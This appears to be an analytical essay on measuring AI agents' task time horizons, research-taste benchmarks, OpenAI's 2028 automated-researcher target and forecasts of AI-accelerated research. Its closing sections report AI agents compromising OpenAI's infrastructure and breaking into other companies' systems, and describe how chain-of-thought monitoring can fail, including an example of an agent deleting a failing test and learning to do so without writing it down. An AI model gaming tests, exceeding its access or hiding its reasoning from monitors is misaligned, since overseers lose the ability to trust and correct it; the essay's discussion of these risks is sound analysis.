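METR first times people on a set of tasks. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, took a few seconds. In one task of about an hour, people had to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. One eight-hour task was to make a tool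 for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

The researchers hired skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8)), while an ordinary average would be five.

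An AI agent then attempts each task several times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a finer scale, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent got the score without doing the work.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's probability of success, *p*, on a task of any length:

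*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so METR can read the 50% horizon off the curve. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. The formula is easier to use when written as odds: *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

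For example, METR put the time horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^*β* = 4 and *β* is about 0.815. For a task that takes a person 24 hours, or three working days, GPT-5's odds of success would be (137/1,440)^0.815, or about 0.15, which is a 13% chance.

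### What 27 hours means

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly three and a half working days, which fits OpenAI's description of an intern that can handle some tasks of "a few days", but only if a 50% chance of success is enough.

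The table compares GPT-5 with a model that has a 27-hour horizon. It assumes that success falls equally steeply for both, which may not be true.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 5 hours | 35% | 80% |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 13% | 52% |
| 40 hours (five working days) | 9% | 42% |

By this calculation, the newer model's 80% horizon is about five hours. Other methods give similar answers. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put the newer model's 80% horizon at 4.5 to 7 hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, which would put it at just under nine hours.

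Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in the internal data for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which would make the chart-based estimates about nine hours and six hours. These figures suggest that the best models can fairly reliably finish about a day's work of the kind METR tests, or somewhat less.

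Running an agent that succeeds about half the time several times over may not make success nearly certain. METR's explanation of its method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed third, so even unlimited attempts would bring the success rate to about 67%. If every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss, five attempts would bring it to 97%.

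METR's tasks also differ from the work of a researcher who already knows the project. They are self-contained, so the people METR timed started without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this with a small set of real fixes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

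If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours would take someone who knew the code 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The ratio comes from a few fixes and is probably too high for a large new project, where everybody has a lot to learn. Still, this difference in familiarity with the code may explain much of why OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, when the formula predicts over 70% for tasks of that length.

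METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours may take an agent only a few. Pachocki was referring to running time when he spoke in April of models working by themselves for a couple of days. An agent that made good use of two full days could be doing a job that would take a person weeks.

### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

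Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The same number of hours would cover about 94 attempts of 27 hours each. Only about half of the human attempts at the study's longer tasks succeeded, so perhaps 48 of the 94 would produce a usable time.

METR has therefore relied more on estimates. In January it expanded its collection to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. According to Faisal, the human times in the November collection are mostly estimates too. An estimate of 30 hours for a job that nobody has done under test conditions could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

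The older collection also had too few tasks that the best models failed. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because a few long tasks determined the result. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It needed harder tasks to produce useful estimates for newer models.

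But new tasks can change the results for old models. In the January update, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

For this reason, it is unwise to infer a trend from figures based on different task collections. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's 3.6 months. Most likely, the new tasks are harder for models than their estimated human times suggest, or the 12-hour figure was too high. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered this much too conservative. The November figure was close to her January guess, though it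 was measured on harder tasks.

Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

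The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used 228 tasks and 26 models to test the formula's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range the assumption held fairly well. A model whose time horizon went from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's chart a poor guide to the future, but it doesn't undermine the recent part, since the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

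### Extending the trend to March 2028

From METR's report on 20 November 2026 to the middle of March 2028 is about 15.8 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that allows 4.4 doublings, so the horizon would be

27 × 2^4.4 ≈ 570 hours.

That is about 14 working weeks. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the model would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about two and a half to three and a half weeks. Either figure would be much longer than an intern's few days.

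The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the seven-month doubling time that METR originally measured for 2019 to 2025, the horizon in March 2028 would be about 130 hours, a little over three working weeks. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November was about 12 hours instead of 27, an unbroken trend would reach 570 hours just over four months late.

So far, people who relied on the slower trend have been too cautious. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. They noted that if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 lasted, this could happen in 2027 or even late 2026. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about September 2027.

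Kwa and colleagues also listed what could change the trend. Progress could slow if companies can't keep increasing the computing power they use for training as rapidly as they have been. More training on long tasks or AI that helps with AI research could speed it up. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this last effect has already begun.

The trend could also continue on METR's tasks while becoming less relevant to research. A computer can score a 27-hour programming task, but few 14-week research projects can be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being unlike earlier work or taking place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they were improving on them about as fast as on tidier ones, which is some evidence against a sudden stall. Even the messiest tasks were much tidier than a typical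 research project.

METR's definition of a task rules out some easier ways to reach 570 hours. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up. A long task must be one piece of work in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault. This makes time horizon better evidence of progress towards the 2028 target than running time.

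It may be impossible to check the extrapolation properly when the time comes. METR would have to pay for about eight years of work to get one human attempt at each of 30 tasks that take 14 weeks apiece, and some of the attempts would fail.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can decide which experiments to run. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark covers only experiment design and interpretation, because the problem in each task is already chosen.

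The eight tasks are new, open-ended problems of the kind researchers at leading AI laboratories work on. The model designs an experiment and describes it to a separate coding agent, which writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The model then decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. The work ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, or when 120 hours have passed.

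In the earlier example of an agent that fails too often on long tasks, a model taking a test like TasteVal would have to raise the agent's success rate and decide for itself what to investigate first. This assignment is much less specific than an intern's, but still narrower than an automated researcher's.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing power the experiments need. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power has twice the taste. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

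This is impressive, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly better than the experts. Each task had an average of three experts. The best of their attempts is a harder standard than a typical one, but it may be much worse than what the best person in a large laboratory could do.

The rate of recent progress on the benchmark also depends on how it is measured. The best models' advantage in terms of computing power has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Performance measured by the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

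Part of the explanation may be that experiments bring smaller gains as the work goes on, so a small improvement in the result can look like a huge improvement in efficiency. Suppose each doubling of chip-hours adds 10 points, and an expert reaches 60 points with 40 chip-hours. A model that scores 10 points higher than the expert with the same number of chip-hours will reach 60 points with 20 and 70 points with 40. It is twice as efficient as the expert, but its final score is only 17% higher.

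Efficiency is still valuable to a laboratory that is short of chips. If better choices of experiments made its computing power go 2.3 times as far, training methods would improve about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3), by Cotra's square-root formula. But this assumes that models choose equally well in experiments of every size, which is doubtful. TasteVal's entire budget is small enough for one chip to use up in less than two days, and ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents found in the spring did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

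An older project, *TastyBench*, distinguishes tactical taste, which is skill at designing experiments and analysing their results, from strategic taste, which is skill at picking a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look. It compares tactical taste to choosing how to climb a mountain and strategic taste to choosing which mountain to climb. TasteVal is almost entirely a test of tactical taste. It provides good evidence that models can work on looser assignments than OpenAI's definition of an intern requires, but very little evidence about whether they can set their own.

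### Tasks where people have to judge the result

METR's November update included a test that comes closer to measuring strategic taste. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems that its own researchers could use, and its staff scored the proposals. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

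Proposing a new evaluation is a realistic assignment, since METR designs evaluations professionally and knows what it needs. A useful proposal has to be practical to run and has to measure something important that existing tests miss. None of the models' proposals was good enough to use, but Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Another improvement of that size could produce a usable proposal.

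Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This skill is relevant to AI research because a researcher choosing between two explanations often has to weigh arguments before any experiment can settle the matter. METR had been using a similar exercise for some months. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of the five tasks used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, and another was a contest to train a small language model quickly.

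The difference between these results and the 27-hour horizon is consistent with how companies train models. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks that are slow to score, and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. METR has too few tasks that need this kind of judgment to estimate a doubling time for them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

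Anthropic tried to measure this sort of judgment in August with a benchmark called TASTE, which is unrelated to TasteVal. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, and the best model agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model did better than guessing but clearly worse than a person.

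TASTE is not an outside test, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its models look bad. A bigger problem is that the benchmark rewards agreement with researchers. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for being right when they were wrong. In TasteVal, the score depended on the results of experiments, and the model could learn from each result before choosing the next step. Models may be worse at judging ideas in advance than at improving them through trial and error. If so, a laboratory could get good work from them on a loosely stated problem if the experiments were cheap enough to repeat.

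## The March 2028 target of an automated AI researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for its automated AI researcher. It repeated that date in September 2026, when it reported "strong progress" towards the goal. Over those eleven months, OpenAI changed its description of the system a good deal, mostly about what work people would still do.

### From "fully automated" to "in tandem"

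In the October livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, Pachocki spoke of a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher". Altman called it a "legitimate AI researcher" and noted that it would arrive almost exactly five years after GPT-4. The Decoder took this to mean a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects.

By March 2026 Pachocki was describing more than a single automated researcher. He expected OpenAI to reach a point "where you kind of have a whole research lab in a data center", as The Decoder quoted him. Many agents would work together on problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even in economics and politics. But he said that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals", which the October description had not mentioned.

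The June roadmap was the most cautious version of the target. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may" have AI systems doing "a significant fraction of our research" "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that automating everything was not the future they wanted. In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, a much narrower range of subjects than in March. Fortune (2026) still expected the system to set its own research questions.

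Some of these versions could describe the same system. One that can run a project alone can also work under supervision, and a person can set a goal such as "make the agent reliable on long tasks" while leaving the system to choose the questions. June's version is different because it is a prediction of how much of the work AI will do. If AI did 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028, the company could reasonably claim to have met the June description, but not to have a fully automated researcher. As with the intern goal, the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide what counts as meeting the target.

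### Judging a project before it is finished

Pachocki explained in his podcast interview with Effron, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, how he expects models to get from tasks of a few days to much longer ones. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A six-month project produces its score only after six months, and that single score doesn't show which of several thousand decisions helped. Pachocki therefore wants models to learn to evaluate partial progress. He thinks some of this ability comes from pretraining, which gives a model an idea of what good half-finished work looks like. He would expect models to manage longer and longer tasks even without much more reinforcement learning.

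He didn't say how OpenAI trains this ability, but in one textbook method, a judge, which could be another model, estimates at each stage how likely the project is to succeed. The agent's score for a stage is the change in that estimate. Suppose a project starts at 20%. Finding the probable cause of a fault raises the estimate to 35%, a failed experiment lowers it to 30%, and a fix that works brings it to 100%. The three scores are +15, −5 and +70, which add up to 80. That is the final result minus the starting estimate, so any mistakes in the judge's intermediate estimates cancel out in the total.

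They cancel only if the project reaches its end. A company that wants to train on six-month projects can't wait six months for every attempt. If it stops this one after the failed experiment, the total is +10 and depends on the judge's opinion at that moment. If the judge scores neat graphs too highly, the agent will learn to make them.

Even an accurate judge may not help an agent that never considers the best approach. Pachocki (2025) gave an example in *Automating Discovery*, a talk from August of that year. OpenAI had entered a system in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, where programmers spend ten hours on one very difficult problem. He said it beat everyone except one person, who used a novel approach that the system had not looked for. The system had optimised its code very well and was making progress, but on a worse idea. He drew the same lesson from the Olympiad problem that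 had defeated OpenAI's model that summer. The company's models have since solved much harder problems, so they clearly miss fewer ideas now. But an agent on a year-long project has far more opportunities to settle for a worse approach, and nobody else is working on the same problem to show it what it missed.

### Training on work that is hard to score

Pachocki believes that long tasks and hard-to-score tasks present much the same difficulty, and he said OpenAI had seen very encouraging signs that reinforcement learning works on more general tasks. Effron wasn't sure. It seemed to him that companies could use the technique to improve one chosen area at a time, without the skill spreading much further. Pachocki replied that a model meant to cure cancer has to be connected to the real world and learn from experiments, and that this was compatible with scaling up simple algorithms. That is probably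 true, but it leaves open whether skills learned on scored tasks carry over to unscored ones.

Pachocki's later essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced the intern, gives some support to Effron's doubt. He writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but that automating AI and alignment research is more urgent. If skills spread easily from one field to another, OpenAI would have less need to choose between them.

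In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

OpenAI doesn't need to solve this problem for every field to meet its 2028 target. AI research is a fairly favourable case because a lot of it ends in a measurable result, such as a benchmark score or a training time. Choosing a research direction is hard to score, but METR has been getting better proposals for new evaluations from models, which is some evidence that they are improving at this too. Such skills may still be improving, but more slowly than programming.

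### Learning on the job

A person who joins a laboratory gets better at the work over months, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works. Whatever it learns on a job has to be in its context, the text it can read at that moment. Some researchers think this is a basic limitation and that models need a new method for continual learning, which means learning after training ends. Effron mentioned that new companies had formed to work on continual learning and that some people had left OpenAI to do so.

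Pachocki found the movement a little puzzling. He agreed that continual learning was the goal, but said OpenAI was already building exactly that. In his view, GPT models have been exciting since GPT-3 because they can learn from their context, and the point of reinforcement learning is to teach them to do this more efficiently. He thought scaling up both kinds of training had brought the most progress so far, though he expected to need more ideas.

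Long projects are difficult because they would generate more text than fits in a model's context. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second produces 1.44 million in eight hours and about 30 million in a month of 21 working days. If the model can read one million tokens at a time, it has to drop or condense about 97% of the month's work. A summary might include the fact that an experiment failed but omit a detail that would have explained another failure three weeks later. Familiarity with a project also helps people a lot, as METR found when it timed outside contractors on its own code.

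Pachocki could reasonably reply that agents can keep shared notes, as Pharos did with the facts it had proved, and that a company that trains new models every few months can include records of the old models' work in the training data. This would be a slow kind of continual learning that needs no new method. It should work for facts and routines, but it may work less well for an experienced researcher's sense of which results to distrust, because people rarely write that down.

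### Access to files, and chips held in reserve

Pachocki also wants agents to use the same interfaces as OpenAI's staff, including the messaging service Slack, where they could learn the background to a project on their own. He had changed his mind about when to do this. In his 2025 talk, he said he had long been reluctant to move quickly into tools and interfaces because models still had so much to learn in isolated environments.

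Effron wondered whether today's models could already solve many of the tasks they fail if they had the right information. OpenAI's own agents are a fair test, since they work inside the company on its code and experiments. In October they finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Better access would probably raise that figure, but it would also let agents do more damage. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. An automated researcher would need wider access than those agents had, and for longer periods.

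OpenAI also sets aside a large part of its computing power for the methods it expects to scale best, even when many smaller projects could make good use of it. Pachocki told Effron that a laboratory can easily spread itself too thin. He asks whether OpenAI understands a method, whether it will keep working at larger scale, and whether later research can build on it. His reason, given in the essay, is that progress in algorithms tends to go along with access to computing power. He sees most new algorithms as "discoveries along the path of scaling".

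The correlation may have other causes, because the laboratories with the most chips can also hire the most researchers. A rule that favours well-understood methods could also deny resources to the next important one. Reasoning models came out of a research project called RLSlow, which first gave OpenAI confidence in mid-2023 that it could scale up their training. Before those results, it would have been hard to answer yes to all three of Pachocki's questions. If the 2028 system needs another idea as important, someone has to run the small experiments that might lead to it.

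### When agents are ten times faster

Suppose all of this works and OpenAI gets much faster agents. Its research would speed up by less than the agents do, for the reason that applied to coding earlier. If agents take over a fraction *f* of the work on a project and do it *s* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

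If agents make 80% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. A project that used to take 50 weeks would take 14, with four weeks for the agents' part and still ten for the people's part.

| Share of the work that agents take over | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
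| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once agents are ten times faster, giving them more of the work usually helps more than speeding them up again. In the 50-week project, making them 100 times faster saves less than four of the remaining 14 weeks, while raising their share of the work from 80% to 95% saves almost seven. The vagueness of "significant fraction" in the June roadmap therefore matters a great deal. However good the agents are, OpenAI's research could at most double in speed if that fraction is half, but could become up to 100 times faster if it is 99%.

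Supervision also takes time. If people need five extra weeks to direct the agents and check their work, the 14-week project takes 19 weeks and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. OpenAI's promise to keep its automated researcher under human supervision therefore reduces the speed-up, and the reduction grows as the agents get faster, because supervision takes up a larger share of the total time.

The formula leaves out one important benefit because it describes a single project whose stages follow one another. A laboratory with cheap agents would also start projects that it could not have staffed before, and one person might direct five of them at once. Total output could then grow faster than the speed of any one project, at least until the projects began to compete for the same reviewers and chips.

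### Chips as a separate limit

An agent that writes code faster does not shorten a training run that takes two weeks on a given set of chips. The supply of chips also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. A laboratory with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a typical experiment uses 7,200 chip-hours, the laboratory can run 100 that month, even if its researchers have 10,000 ideas.

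Having 10,000 ideas still helps if the system can tell which 100 to test, or can test them in smaller experiments. TasteVal suggests that models are becoming good at getting more from limited computing power, a skill that would partly substitute for chips. How far it can do so is one of the main disagreements about automated research. Under the square-root formula that Cotra used for Anthropic, a hundred times as much research labour with the same computing power would improve training methods ten times as fast. The gain would be much smaller if ideas that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones, because the laboratory would have to keep running large experiments to find out which ideas work.

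The agents also need chips. In his recap, Altman described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Those chips can't serve customers or train the next model while they run the intern. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

In October 2025, Altman said the company had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. He hoped eventually to add a gigawatt every week but did not commit to this. He also said that thousands of people were building a single site in Abilene, Texas. Pachocki expects AI to improve the hardware it runs on, which would help, but chips with a better design would still have to be manufactured and installed in data centres. An automated researcher has yet to produce such a design, so little of that work is likely to happen by March 2028.

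### A forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects something much stronger than OpenAI's target to arrive sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

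METR's assessment of Anthropic was the group's biggest reason. Starting from METR's rounded estimate that progress was twice as fast as before, the group calculated that AI was speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, based on Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

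Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends:

| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
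| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but they aren't independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate and on reports from Anthropic and its staff, so one mistake could shift several of the dates in the same direction. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were only a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, and most of the surprise would disappear.

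The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, the whole group expected AI to replace the best researchers before the date that Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given in April for coding alone. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, but these forecasts moved this far largely because of one partly redacted report, so they could also move back.

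The forecast should be checkable well before the end of 2027. One version of the November calculation assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The gain above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in those six months, a factor of 3.5. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had extrapolated the same kind of quantity, the speed-up minus one, for coding. If the gain grows by a factor of 3.5 again, AI will be speeding up progress by a factor of about 3.5 in May 2027. A careful measurement below 2 would be strong evidence against a superhuman researcher that year. A delay caused by a deliberate pause would not count against the forecasters, who exclude that case and are calling for a pause.

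### People and institutions as the limit

Kapoor and colleagues published their essay on the same day, to announce a non-profit research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what the models can do. Two of them had made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that compared AI to electricity and the internet. The new essay uses medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they want to know whether trials can safely be made faster.

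This claim is mostly about what happens after a discovery, so it could be correct even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. A laboratory might automate its research while the rest of the economy takes decades to absorb the results. The two groups disagree more directly about open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think most evaluations of it measure the wrong thing by using tasks where success is easy to verify.

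Institutions will probably slow OpenAI's research less than they slow medicine, because the company chooses its own tools and doesn't need a regulator's approval for each experiment. But the wide gap between its typical and heaviest users suggests that many of its staff are still learning to use the agents. In November, OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted by Udinmwen. If it chooses to keep them central in 2028 when it no longer has to, people will still set the pace of its research.

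Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation of open-ended research regularly, with newer models and better harnesses, which gives them a fairly clear test. If expert reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, the chasm is closing. Their broader claim would be weaker if organisations began to change as fast as the models do. In software, for example, AI agents have so far increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. If releases caught up, people would no longer seem to limit progress much there.

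Pachocki's September essay is closer to the AI Futures Project's view on speed. He wrote that, based on internal results that neither group has seen, he strongly expects that the current rate of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. Yet OpenAI has not brought its date forward, even though METR's trend, if it continued, would take models from tasks of a few days to tasks of about 14 working weeks by March 2028. The date may have been cautious. It may also allow for delays, since Pachocki argued in the same essay that no laboratory had made its systems safe enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

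## What Pachocki says about monitoring and slowing down

Between April and September 2026, Pachocki became more worried about whether OpenAI could monitor its models. In April he described reading a model's chain of thought as a promising but incomplete tool, and said the industry had to be ready to slow down, depending on what it observed. Over the following months, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that reading the chain of thought was becoming less reliable and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

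### Why OpenAI leaves the chain of thought alone

In chain-of-thought monitoring, people read the steps a reasoning model writes out, often with the help of another AI model, to look for signs of bad behaviour. This helps only if the steps reflect what the model is actually doing. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki explained why he thought they would. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's answers to be polite and kind, so an answer may leave out the model's real motives. It doesn't train the chain of thought this way. It scores the result, so the steps affect the score only by helping to produce a good result.

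A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass might write in its chain of thought that deleting the test would be quicker than fixing the bug, and then delete the test. If a company penalised the agent whenever it wrote such a sentence, the agent could learn to stop deleting tests, or to delete them without writing the sentence. Its chains of thought would look better either way, so the company could no longer use them to tell which it had learned.

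Pachocki gave this as his main reason for hiding the chain of thought in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If customers could read it, he said, OpenAI would eventually have to train it to be helpful and harmless, like everything else they see. Hiding the chain of thought also kept rivals from training their own models on it, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason.

He compared chain-of-thought monitoring to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the activity inside a model's network. Nobody trains that activity to look good to an inspector either, but it is much harder to understand than a chain of thought, which is in English by default. He also expected monitoring to keep up with the models, because if they became more capable by reasoning for longer, supervisors would have more to read.

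OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, but that researchers worried changes in training, data or scale could undermine this monitoring. Leaving the reasoning alone during training is also harder than it sounds. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

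In April, Pachocki was hopeful about the method but said it was nowhere near a complete solution to alignment. He valued it largely as a research tool. For example, researchers can use it to study whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives, and what they learn may lead them to quite different remedies, such as changing the pretraining data.

### Why the method is weakening

In September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's evaluations showed the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And improved pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write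 no reasoning.

Later findings from the UK AI Security Institute's tests support this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

In April, Pachocki expected supervision to scale along with models' reasoning. Models' growing ability to do without written reasoning undercuts that expectation, because a monitor cannot read steps that a model didn't write. He also said then that models should eventually talk to users while working instead of showing them the chain of thought. The mixing of reasoning and messages complicates this idea, because the more a model talks to users as it works, the more of its thinking probably ends up in text that OpenAI has to train.

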